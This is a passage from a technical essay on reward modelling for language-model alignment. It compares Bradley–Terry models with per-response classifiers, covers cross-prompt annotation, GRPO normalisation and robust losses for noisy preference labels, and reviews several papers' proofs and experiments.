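Annotators make mistakes, so a reward model that agrees with their labels doesn't necessarily have the true order. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the better response with probability ξ(Δr), which is at least 0.5 and grows with Δr, the size of the gap in true reward. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model are special cases. Their Proposition 9 then tries to get from agreement with labels to agreement with the truth. It supposes that

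$$P(\text{model agrees with label}) \ge 1-\delta\varepsilon, \qquad 0<\delta<1,\quad \varepsilon<0.15$$

If disagreement averages at most δε, it can reach ε for at most a fraction δ of the gaps (this is Markov's inequality). For all other gaps, the proposition says that the model orders a pair correctly with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\xi^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\xi)^2$$

If ξ is also at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²) on all but a fraction κ of pairs, then the share of all pairs ordered correctly is at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ.

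The problem is the proposition's premise, which requires the model to agree with more than 85% of labels, because δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. A model can memorise its training labels, but the proposition concerns the whole population of pairs. On fresh labels, even a model with the perfect order disagrees with every mistaken label, so no model can agree with them more often than 1 minus the annotators' average error rate. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, that error rate ranges from 5% to 38%, which they describe as realistic.

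Even when the premise is possible, the guarantee is weak. If the error rate is e, then δε can't be smaller than e, and 4ε + δ can't be smaller than 4√e. The best that Proposition 9 can promise is therefore 1 − 4√e:

| Annotators' error rate | Highest possible agreement with fresh labels | Best possible guarantee of correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 60% |
| 5% | 95% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | none |
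| 25% | 75% | premise impossible |
| 38% | 62% | premise impossible |

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If they disagreed only because they made independent mistakes about a shared true order, they erred on at least 16% of comparisons, and the proposition would not apply to their labels regardless of the model.

Fortunately, the order argument doesn't need Proposition 9. A model that orders a pair correctly agrees with a fresh label on it with probability ξ, and a model that gets the pair wrong agrees with probability 1 − ξ. Averaging over pairs gives

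$$\text{highest possible agreement} - \text{actual agreement} = \mathbb{E}\big[(2\xi-1)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{pair misordered}\}\big]$$

Suppose annotators err a quarter of the time on every pair, so that 2ξ − 1 is 0.5. A model that agrees with 70% of fresh labels, when the ceiling is 75%, then misorders 10% of pairs. If some pairs are harder than others, a model close to the ceiling can make many mistakes only where ξ is near 0.5, which under the assumption about annotators means pairs of nearly equal quality. The shortfall from the ceiling is what matters, so agreement need not be high in absolute terms. However, a developer with one label per pair doesn't know where the ceiling is.

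### Trade-offs between prompts

Best-of-N chooses separately for every prompt, whereas reinforcement learning trains one network to answer them all, and an improvement on one prompt can make answers to another worse. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example with a model that has to answer three prompts in the same style. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

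| Style | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Style C has the highest total, although it isn't the best on any prompt. If its rewards were 0.1 on all three prompts, the order within each prompt would stay the same, but C would have the lowest total. No method can tell these two cases apart from order alone. Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, the trained model's utility can fall short of the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from.

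This is a worst case, and real models can tell most prompts apart. But the paper suggests that backtracking in mathematical reasoning resembles style C, because it helps across many problems but looks like clutter on any problem that didn't need it. In the paper's test, Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the annotator and compared two correct answers. It chose the one without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

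Bradley–Terry infers the size of the gap between two responses from how often people choose one over the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this doesn't measure how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so both pairs get a large gap even though the second matters far more. Zhao and colleagues add that nobody can verify the relation Bradley–Terry assumes between noise and strength of preference.

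The objection seems right, and it weakens both sides' arguments. Order is not enough for trade-offs between prompts, but the magnitudes from Bradley–Terry are a poor substitute for knowing how much each improvement is worth. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for over 25,000 pairs. Models trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the models trained on amounts had been trained to predict them.

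### Several rewards and absolute thresholds

Developers often add the scores of two reward models, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The spacing between scores then matters as well as their order, even for best-of-N. In an example by Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference answer 90% of the time on both properties, and another beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Relative to the reference answer, their Bradley–Terry rewards are 2.2 + 2.2 and −0.2 + 4.6, so the sums are equal. Applying an increasing transformation to either reward model, which keeps its order, can break the tie in favour of either response. With the log-sigmoid transformation, the sum becomes the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both properties (if judgments of the two are independent), and the balanced response wins.

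A reward threshold for filtering training data works if the order is right across all prompts, as in the strong form of order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the rewards then only moves the threshold, and a few responses of known quality are enough to find it again. Getting the order right within each prompt isn't enough, and neither are Bradley–Terry scores with a free C(x). One way around this is the reference value r_ref(x) that Wang and colleagues use. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of rewards for each prompt from 64 sampled responses, and for harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal.

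### Normalising rewards within a group

Some reinforcement learning algorithms already discard part of what a reward model provides. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and replaces each reward by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of responses. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the response's probability up or down. Subtracting the mean removes C(x), and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a prompt with rewards 0, 0.01 and 0.02 produces the same advantages as one with 0, 1 and 2. Any information about which prompt matters more is gone. The spacing within the group stays. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while 0, 1.9 and 2 become −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76, so the middling response gets almost as strong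 a push as the best one.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also removes the spacing between rewards. It ranks the responses in each group and assigns evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. The paper compares this method with GRPO on summarisation and chat, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and a learned reward model. The rank-based method reached higher rewards throughout training, even though it ignored the size of the rewards. A language model acting as judge also preferred its outputs at most checkpoints.

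This is the best practical evidence that reinforcement learning can do without a reward model's magnitudes. Part of the gain may come from bigger steps, however, because evenly spaced advantages are larger on average. Choi and colleagues derive a formula that gives a gradient variance about 1.7 times as high with eight responses per prompt, and they note that the policy also moves away from its starting point faster. A comparison at equal KL divergence would separate the effect of ranks from that of bigger steps. The algorithm needs only the order from the reward model because it chooses the distances itself, by spacing the advantages evenly.

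## Can an ordinary binary classifier replace Bradley–Terry?

If a developer only needs responses in the right order, the reward model doesn't have to predict the outcome of a comparison. Sun and colleagues propose to predict something simpler, namely whether a response, taken by itself, is one that wins. Their per-response classifier takes four steps:

1. Split each preference pair into two separate examples.
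2. Label the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, and discard the record of which two belonged together.
3. Train any binary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and one response.
4. Use the classifier's logit, the log-odds of label 1, as the reward.

For the user panicking about a presentation, the warm answer gets label 1 and the blunt answer gets label 0. If the trained classifier gives a new answer a 73% chance of label 1, that answer's reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

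If the classifier is a neural network with output s, the two halves of a pair together contribute the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_{\text{chosen}})\big) - \log \sigma\big(-s(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Doing the same in the classifier's loss would make the second term much larger. The classifier therefore has a fixed zero point, and a reward of 0 means an even chance of winning.

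Since no score depends on another response, the classifier doesn't have to be a neural network. Sun and colleagues also use LightGBM, which builds its predictions from many small decision trees. A plain classifier is certainly easier to set up there than Bradley–Terry, which they say rules out LightGBM because it needs a network that scores both responses with the same weights. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since LightGBM also offers a ranking objective that works on pairs.

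### From single labels to the order of a pair

Sun and colleagues connect the classifier to order consistency through a union bound. If the classifier gives the chosen response a positive logit and the rejected one a negative logit, the pair is in the right order. A misordered pair therefore requires at least one classification mistake, which gives

$$P(\text{pair misordered}) \le P(\text{chosen classified as loser}) + P(\text{rejected classified as winner})$$

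with the annotator's label as the standard. (Their printed formula counts agreements where it should count mistakes, but this is evidently what they mean.)

The bound is too loose to explain why the method works. Suppose annotators never err and compare random responses to the same prompt. A response that is better than a fraction q of the others then wins with probability q. The best possible classifier predicts a win whenever q is above 0.5, and it still misclassifies a quarter of the chosen responses and a quarter of the rejected ones. The bound then allows half of all pairs to be misordered, the same as random guessing. But the logit, log(q/(1−q)), rises with q, so a reward model that uses it can order every pair correctly even though it often misclassifies single responses.

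The second connection is between the logit and the Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose choices follow Bradley–Terry. Write u = exp(r) for a response's strength, v for the strength of its opponent, and v̄ for the average strength of all possible opponents. The response's chance of winning is then an average over opponents:

$$P(\text{win}) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\frac{u}{u+v}\right] \ge \frac{u}{u+\bar v}$$

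The inequality is Jensen's. The fraction is a convex function of the opponent's strength, so its average is at least its value at the average strength. Turning both sides into log-odds gives

$$s = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{win}) \ge r - \log \bar v$$

The last term is the same for every response, so the logit is an upper bound on the Bradley–Terry reward, up to a constant.

However, an upper bound on each reward doesn't determine the order. If the inequality only guarantees that one response scores at least 1 and another at least 2, the first may still score 3 and the second 2. The order follows from a simpler fact. Against any given opponent, a response with a higher reward is more likely to win, so it also has a higher average chance of winning, provided that both responses face the same range of opponents. Here is an example in which half of all opponents have a reward of −2 and the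 other half a reward of 2:

| Bradley–Terry reward | Chance of winning | Classifier's logit | Jensen bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.259 | −1.05 | −3.33 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.939 | 2.74 | 2.67 |

The logits have the right order but not the right spacing. A gap of 2 shrinks to 1.05 in the middle and to 1.69 at the top. In general, if p is the chance of beating a particular opponent and P its average over opponents, a small increase in reward raises the logit by a factor of

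$$\frac{ds}{dr} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_j(p)}{P(1-P)}$$

which never exceeds 1. Best-of-N sampling is indifferent to this shrinkage, but KL-regularised reinforcement learning isn't.

### Two prompts of unequal quality

If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, they judge responses to different prompts against different alternatives. Suppose one prompt has responses of quality 5 and 6, and another has responses of quality 0 and 1. From these labels, the classifier has to learn that a response of quality 5 loses and one of quality 1 wins.

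This does no harm within a prompt if the classifier can infer from the prompt how good the responses are likely to be. It then learns a threshold between 5 and 6 for one prompt and between 0 and 1 for the other, and best-of-N picks the right response both times. But the scores are wrong across prompts, since a 1 ranks above a 5, and a developer who filters training data with a single threshold would keep the worse response. Bradley–Terry doesn't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores, which is also a problem for filtering, but its labels don't train the model to rank a 1 above a 5.

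Without information about the prompt, the classifier can also misorder responses to the same prompt. A logistic regression whose only input is the response's true worth, fitted to the four examples, gives each unit of worth a weight of about 0.16. The weight is positive, so the order is still correct, but the signal is very weak. Suppose the regression also takes response length as an input, and on both prompts the better response is the longer one in three pairs out of four. It then gives length a weight of about 2.2 and leaves worth at 0.16, so it scores the longer response higher every time and misorders a quarter of the pairs. A Bradley–Terry model with the same two inputs orders every pair correctly, because within each pair the winner is worth exactly 1 more than the loser.

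A more flexible classifier that isn't given the prompt can fit all four labels with a score that rises as a response's worth goes from 0 to 1, falls towards 5 and rises again to 6. But on a third prompt with responses worth 1 and 5, it would score the one worth 1 higher.

Real classifiers receive the prompt, but they typically have only one pair of responses per prompt, so they must infer the usual quality of responses to that prompt from similar prompts. If they do this badly, they will probably rely too much on cues that mean the same thing for every prompt, such as length, and too little on cues whose usual level varies from prompt to prompt.

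### The 12,000-run experiment

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of the paper, tested how much of this matters in practice. The experiments used six language models, which were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, each with about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Each model wrote 10 responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt.

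Open-source gold reward models replaced human annotators. The simulated annotator chose the better of two responses with probability σ(kΔr), where Δr is the gap in their gold rewards, so it made more mistakes on close pairs. The team varied k from 0.5 to 10, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%, and varied the number of labelled pairs between 5,000 and 40,000.

All the reward models took the same input, a frozen embedding that Gemma 2B had computed once for each response. The team trained a small Bradley–Terry network, a classifier network of the same shape, and a LightGBM classifier with default settings on these embeddings. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and scored the picks with the gold reward model. The experiment took 12,960 runs to cover every combination of six language models, two datasets, three ways of choosing pairs,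 six noise levels, four dataset sizes, three reward models and five random seeds.

With 40,000 labelled pairs, the comparison came out as follows:

| k | Annotation errors, harmless | Annotation errors, helpful | Generally ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | classifier |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | classifier |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | classifier |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | Bradley–Terry, or level |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Bradley–Terry |
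| 10 | 5% | 5% | Bradley–Terry |

As errors became more common, the classifiers' performance fell less than Bradley–Terry's. With k fixed at 1, they did better than Bradley–Terry at every dataset size and improved more steadily as the number of labels grew. The two kinds of classifier performed about equally well, so the advantage doesn't come from the decision trees. Sun and colleagues also measured how often the chosen response beat the median response and its percentile among the 500, and the classifiers generally did better on both measures. The full version of the paper added two other collections of prompts, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and the classifiers again generally did better.

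The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The charts show gold reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.75 for the harmless data and from 2 to 9 for the helpful data. Sun and colleagues don't convert the differences into win rates, so it is unclear whether a user would notice them.

It is also unclear which row of the table applies to human annotators. The lower bound on the error rate of InstructGPT's contractors, 16%, is close to the row where Bradley–Terry is ahead or level, but their true error rate may well be higher.

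### Why noise might favour the classifier

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues explain the result by splitting the variance of the win probability into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{i,j}(p_{ij}) = \mathrm{Var}_i(P_i) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(p_{ij})\big]$$

Here p_ij is the chance that i beats j, and P_i is the chance that i beats a random opponent. Bradley–Terry has to learn the left-hand side, while the classifier has to learn only the first term on the right. The paper concludes that the classifier's target is easier to learn because it varies less.

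This argument isn't convincing as it stands. The classifier's target varies less, but when the classifier ignores the opponent, the second term becomes noise in the labels. In the earlier example, a response with reward 2 wins 98% of the time against weak opponents and 50% against strong ones. The label's average variance around its expected value is 0.134 if the model is given the opponent and 0.192 if it isn't.

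Another explanation comes from expanding both losses for scores near zero. Write Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and S for their sum. Then

$$L_{\text{BT}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\Delta^2}{8}, \qquad L_{\text{classifier}} \approx 2\log 2 - \frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\Delta^2}{16} + \frac{S^2}{16}$$

Both losses initially push the scores apart equally strongly, but for scores near zero, the classifier's loss also approximately includes a penalty on their squared sum. Eisenstein and colleagues added this kind of penalty to Bradley–Terry to fix the level of the rewards. With noisy labels, the best scores are close to zero, where the approximation is good, and the penalty may keep the network from fitting some of the noise. If so, a Bradley–Terry model with the same penalty should match the classifier, but Sun and colleagues did not include one. They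 also gave both networks the same untuned settings, which removes one source of bias but may suit one loss better than the other.

Clean labels favour Bradley–Terry. If annotators make mistakes at the same rate e on every pair, a model given both responses can predict the label with an error rate of e, whereas the best classifier given only one response has an error rate of 25% + e/2. At e = 5% the classifier's error rate is 27.5%, and at e = 38% it is 44%. Ignoring the other response halves the advantage over guessing in both cases, but it lowers accuracy by 22.5 percentage points when labels are clean and by only 6 when they are noisy.

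### Comparing responses to different prompts

The problem with the two prompts occurs because 5 is only compared with 6, and 1 only with 0. If annotators compared responses at random across both prompts and made no mistakes, 6 would beat all three others, 5 would beat two, 1 would beat one and 0 would beat none. Every response would face the same range of opponents, so the classifier's labels would reflect the true order of all four. The training procedure could stay the same, because the classifier already ignores which responses were paired. Bradley–Terry can also use pairs from different prompts, and they help it place responses to those prompts on a common scale.

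Sun and colleagues argue that these cross-prompt comparisons also make annotators more accurate. Suppose the reward gap, multiplied by k, follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The simulated annotators then choose correctly 67.5% of the time if its variance is 1, 72.5% if it is 2, 77.8% if it is 4, and 84.3% if it is 10. The paper describes these as variances of a single response's reward, but by its own formula they are variances of the gap. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within one, pairing across prompts doubles the variance of the gap. An increase from 1 to 2, for example, would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%.

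They prove a more general version. Assume that

- the rewards for each prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution, apart from its centre and spread,
- the annotators' chance of being right rises with the gap, but by less and less.

Cross-prompt pairs then produce at least as many correct labels on average as same-prompt pairs. The theorem is about label accuracy, but a correct label can still be useless for the task. For example, knowing that 5 beats 1 doesn't help a reward model choose between 5 and 6.

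Best-of-500 always selects among responses to one prompt, so the experiment measured whether the labels help with that choice. With 40,000 labels and k = 1, cross-prompt pairs gave substantially better results for all three reward models, on both datasets and with all six language models.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues built two artificial datasets, using the gold reward model to rank the 10 responses to each training prompt. One dataset paired the two middle responses. With these near-equal pairs, ordinary same-prompt training often produced reward models that barely improved the gold reward, and cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. The other dataset paired the best response with the worst, and there cross-prompt pairs made little difference. Across all the settings, cross-prompt pairs helped more where the same-prompt gaps were smaller. Random pairs had gaps about as small as those between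 the middle responses, so an ordinary dataset probably has the same lack of variety.

#### Wide gaps or narrow ones?

This advice need not conflict with the convergence theorem, from which Sun and colleagues concluded that annotators should compare responses with similar rewards. The problem in the theorem is near-certain choices, whereas the argument for cross-prompt pairs is that they help avoid near-ties, where the labels are almost random. The best reward gap is somewhere between these extremes.

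Statisticians can calculate where, using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation pins down a model's parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, applies this idea to a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's components. If d is the difference between the two embeddings and p the probability that the first response wins, one comparison contributes

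$$I = p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$$

The first factor is largest for an even match and the second for responses with very different embeddings. Suppose only one direction of the embedding affects the reward. The information about its weight is then proportional to Δ²p(1−p), where Δ is the reward gap:

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Relative information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
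| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

The most informative pair has a gap of about 2.4. In the experiment, an error rate of 28–30% at k = 1 corresponds to a typical gap a little under 1, so wider gaps should help, as Sun and colleagues found. At k = 10 the annotators already choose correctly 95% of the time, so there is much less reason to widen the gaps.

But an embedding has many directions, and responses to different prompts also differ in subject matter, so their embeddings will usually be further apart than those of two responses to the same prompt. This greater distance makes the updates from cross-prompt pairs larger, as *When Distance Distracts* describes, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

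### Simulated annotators and frozen embeddings

The simulated annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with k times the gold reward as the true reward. This makes the classifier's lead under noise more impressive, because the data satisfy Bradley–Terry's assumptions. It also means the experiment has no cyclic preferences or groups of annotators with opposite tastes. The gold reward model that supplies the labels also scores the results, so both kinds of reward model are trained to recover the same well-behaved function.

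For cross-prompt comparisons, the use of simulated annotators is a more serious weakness. A gold reward model scores every response, so the simulation can compare a poem with tax advice as easily as it compares two poems. A person asked whether a decent poem is better than excellent tax advice might answer almost at random or favour the response to the more important question. The theorem assumes that annotators' accuracy depends only on the reward gap. That is doubtful when the prompts differ, and Sun and colleagues did not test it on people. The gold scores may not be comparable across prompts either. If the gold reward model learned from same-prompt pairs with the Bradley–Terry objective, part of the difference in scores between prompts is arbitrary.

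Best-of-500 depends only on the order of the responses, so it also hides one of the classifier's weaknesses, its compressed gaps between scores. The experiment can't show whether those gaps would lead to a worse policy in reinforcement learning, or whether a different penalty strength would compensate. The team chose best-of-500 partly because reinforcement learning would have required a separate fine-tuned language model for each of the 12,000 runs.

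The frozen embeddings are the largest departure from normal practice, since developers usually train the language model along with the final layer. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how freezing the embeddings affects performance, again using gold reward models as annotators. Small reward models on frozen embeddings always beat a fine-tuned GPT-2. They matched a fine-tuned Gemma 2B on the harmless data, and matched or beat it when labels were scarce or very noisy. On the helpful data they did worse than Gemma, and Gemma improved more with more and cleaner labels.

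The paper mainly argues for sharing embeddings so that other groups can repeat such experiments with little compute. With 10,000 training samples and 4,000 for evaluation, LightGBM took 8 seconds on CPUs and a small network took 28 seconds, while the fine-tuned Gemma 2B took 79 minutes on a GPU. As a demonstration, the team trained and tested 12,000 reward models in less than a day to reproduce earlier findings that averaging several reward models makes best-of-N more reliable. They did not repeat the comparison between the classifier and Bradley–Terry with fine-tuned models.

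*Reviving The Classics* (2025), the group's work on active labelling, also uses Bradley–Terry reward models throughout. It compares eight ways for an algorithm to choose which pairs annotators should judge next, on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Bradley–Terry is a natural choice here because the information in a comparison depends on both responses. A classifier that discards the pairing can't be used to work out which response would be the most informative to compare with a given one.

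There still seems to be no independent replication with fine-tuned reward models. Fine-tuning could help the classifier, because a larger network may be better at inferring what quality to expect on each prompt. It could also help Bradley–Terry, if the larger network extracts more from each pair. Repeating all 12,000 runs would be impractical, since scoring 500 responses per test prompt with a model of this size can take more than 100 GPU-hours per experiment. But many laboratories could do a few dozen runs with a smaller N and human labels, and these would be more informative about the choice of objective than another thousand runs on frozen embeddings.

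## Would another loss on the reward gap do better?

A developer can also keep both the pairs and the reward gap, and replace only the logistic curve that turns the gap into a loss. Most of the candidates come from ordinary classification:

- The hinge loss falls in a straight line and stays at zero once the gap exceeds a margin m.
- The squared-margin loss is lowest when the gap equals m and rises again beyond it.
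- The focal loss, which comes from image recognition, multiplies the logistic loss by (1 − σ(Δ))^γ, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly count for even less.
- The sigmoid loss is the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator did not make.

The table below gives values for each loss, where Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, the margin is 1 and γ = 2. The last column gives the loss's steepness at Δ = −3, which is the weight of such a pair in the gradient.

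| Loss | Formula | Δ = −3 | Δ = −1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Gradient weight at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log σ(Δ) | 3.05 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − Δ) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(Δ))² log σ(Δ) | 2.77 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 1.13 |
| Squared-margin | (1 − Δ)² | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − σ(Δ) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Mislabelled pairs usually have negative gaps. Under the squared-margin loss, a mislabelled pair with a gap of −3 has more than eight times the gradient weight it has under the logistic loss. The squared-margin loss is also the same for a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 3 as for a misranked pair with a gap of −1.

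The focal loss gives a pair with a reward gap of −3 about 21 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 1, compared with 3.5 times for the logistic loss. The extra weight helps if the model is wrong about the pair, but hurts if the annotator mislabeled it. With the sigmoid loss, the weight peaks at 0.25, at a gap of zero, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's ranking hardly changes the model.

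### The order and the size of the gap

Suppose that many annotators judge the same two responses and a fraction p choose a. If a scores higher by Δ, the expected loss is

$$p\,\ell(\Delta) + (1-p)\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

A loss is classification-calibrated if this expression is always lowest at a gap with the right sign, positive when most people choose a and negative when most choose b. All five losses pass this test. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, list where common losses have their lowest point, and the differences are large:

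| Loss | Best gap if 73% choose a | Best gap if 95% choose a |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| Squared-margin | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | infinite | infinite |

The logistic loss recovers the log-odds of the win rate p. The squared-margin loss recovers 2p − 1, from which p can be calculated. The focal loss gives narrower gaps, but they still grow with p. The hinge and sigmoid losses recover only which response the majority prefers. That is enough for best-of-N sampling, but in KL-regularised reinforcement learning the policy would depend on gaps that come from the margin or from whatever stopped training.

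Nishimori and colleagues prove that the minimiser of any classification-calibrated loss ranks all responses correctly if the majority always prefers the better response and every pair can occur in the data. They combine this with their policy-improvement theorem to argue that many losses are good enough for training a policy.

The proof is incomplete because it relies on a theorem about classifiers that can take any value on any input. A reward model can't set the reward gap for each pair separately. If a scores 1 more than b, and b scores 1 more than c, then a must score 2 more than c, but the hinge loss is lowest when all three gaps are 1. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves that calibration is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the right order, and that the hinge loss can fail to produce it.

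Suppose choices follow Bradley–Terry with true rewards of 1.3, 1 and 0, and annotators compare each pair equally often. The expected hinge loss is then lowest at rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The best two responses are tied, although 57% of people prefer the first, and more data would not separate them.

The logistic loss doesn't have this problem. Gao and Zhou show that a loss recovers the order if it is convex, differentiable and never increasing, with a downward slope at zero. Squaring the hinge loss is enough to meet these conditions. The squared-margin loss does not meet them, because it rises beyond the margin, but it has a simple solution when both responses in each pair come from the same policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

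$$r(y) = 2 \times (\text{average win rate of } y) + \text{constant}$$

so it also ranks responses correctly if choices follow Bradley–Terry. The average win rate is also what Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use in place of the log-odds.

### Symmetric losses and flipped labels

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is the same constant K for every gap. The sigmoid loss is symmetric with K = 1. So is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a gap of −1 to 0 at a gap of 1 and is flat on either side. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the expected loss on a pair becomes

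$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon K$$

Label flips scale the loss down and add a constant, and neither change moves the minimum as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. For the logistic loss, the same calculation gives ℓ(Δ) + εΔ, and the extra term pushes the minimum towards smaller gaps. If everybody prefers a and 20% of labels flip, the best gap is 1.4 instead of infinity.

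Label flips bring every win rate closer to one half but leave it on the same side, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the logistic loss would still rank responses correctly. Symmetric losses can therefore rank better only when the data or the model are limited. In an extreme case, Long and Servedio proved that random flips can reduce a linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss to guessing. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) discusses this result and also shows that strong regularisation makes most standard methods robust to flips, so a developer may not need a new loss.

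Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to errors that depend on the position of the better response. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators make no mistakes on those but get half of the others wrong. Swapping the two responses in a pair also reverses its label, so the loss is the same as if every label had a 10% chance of being flipped (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5).

They suggest that this result covers an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. That seems wrong, because the result holds only if annotators' errors don't depend on what the responses contain. Suppose careful annotators would choose GPT-3.5's response in a pair 55% of the time, and a biased annotator reverses 40% of the choices for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's response then gets 67% of the labels, and a reward model trained with any calibrated loss, symmetric or not, will rank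 it higher.

Symmetric losses are also harder to optimise. If ℓ is convex, then K − ℓ(−Δ) is concave, and for a symmetric loss the two are equal. A convex symmetric loss must therefore be a straight line, and a sloping line eventually becomes negative. The unhinged loss of van Rooyen and colleagues is such a line, 1 − Δ, and it has a minimum only if something limits the rewards. The sigmoid and ramp losses never become negative, but they are flat where the model is confidently wrong. This flatness limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also means that training will be slow to correct a reward model that starts with a gap of −3 on a correctly labelled pair. Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose the barrier hinge loss as a compromise. It is convex everywhere but symmetric only over a limited range.

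### Digits with flipped labels

To test symmetric losses, Nishimori and colleagues first used pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the digit's value as the true reward. They drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula and flipped up to 40% of them. They then trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 pairs. The table shows how often the network gave the larger digit the higher reward in 1,000 test pairs, averaged over five runs. About 9% of the labels were wrong before any were flipped, so the second column gives the total share of wrong labels.

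| Labels flipped | Labels against the true order | Logistic | Hinge | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 |
| 10% | 17% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 25% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| 30% | 33% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 |
| 40% | 42% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 |

The sigmoid loss did as well with 30% of labels flipped as the logistic loss did with 10%. With 10% flipped, the share of wrong labels is close to the lower bound of 16% for InstructGPT's contractors, and the sigmoid loss was still 8 points ahead.

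The network trained with the unhinged loss got only 77.7% of pairs right on clean labels because the loss is linear. With outputs limited to between −20 and 20, a linear loss is lowest in total when digits 5 to 9 all score 20 and digits 0 to 4 all score −20. Those scores correctly order the 25 pairs that have one digit in each group, but a model has to guess on the other 20 pairs of different digits, so it would get 77.8% right overall.

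The logistic loss would still find the right order with enough data, so its decline probably comes from memorising wrong labels. The network went through the same 10,000 pairs 100 times, whereas developers usually train reward models for one or two passes. The experiment therefore shows what symmetric losses can do, but it is a poor guide to how much they would help an ordinary reward model.

### Language models without a reward model

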